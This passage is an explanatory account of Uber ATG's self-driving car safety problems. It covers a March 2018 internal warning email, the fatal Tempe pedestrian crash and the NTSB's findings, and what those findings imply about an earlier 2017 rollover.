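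On 13 March 2018 a manager in Uber ATG's testing operations group emailed the head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site that obtained the email, reports that he called the software dangerous and said that the company had not trained its safety drivers properly. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the safety driver or the technology. This seems to conflict with the NTSB's count, in which other vehicles hit Uber's in nearly every crash. Both could be right, since the NTSB counted only crashes in autonomous mode and recorded which vehicle hit which, while the manager was judging causes and may have included crashes with a person driving.

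Five days after the email, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber ATG's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of safety drivers, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture", and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber ATG had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. This time Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months, commissioned an outside review, and returned in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph limit.

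These findings make it harder to trust the unpublished review of March 2017. An organisation that still had no safety manager in 2018 was probably not well equipped to investigate its own crash over a weekend a year earlier. But the findings cannot show what the Volvo's software did when the Honda appeared. The car in the 2018 crash ran version 2018.071.3p1, after another year of development, and the NTSB does not say when Uber introduced action suppression. Even if the earlier car had this feature, it would have made little difference to the rollover, because the Honda came into view less than a second before impact, leaving almost no time to brake even without the delay. The software also failed in a different way in 2018. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, with nothing blocking the view, but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an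 unknown object.
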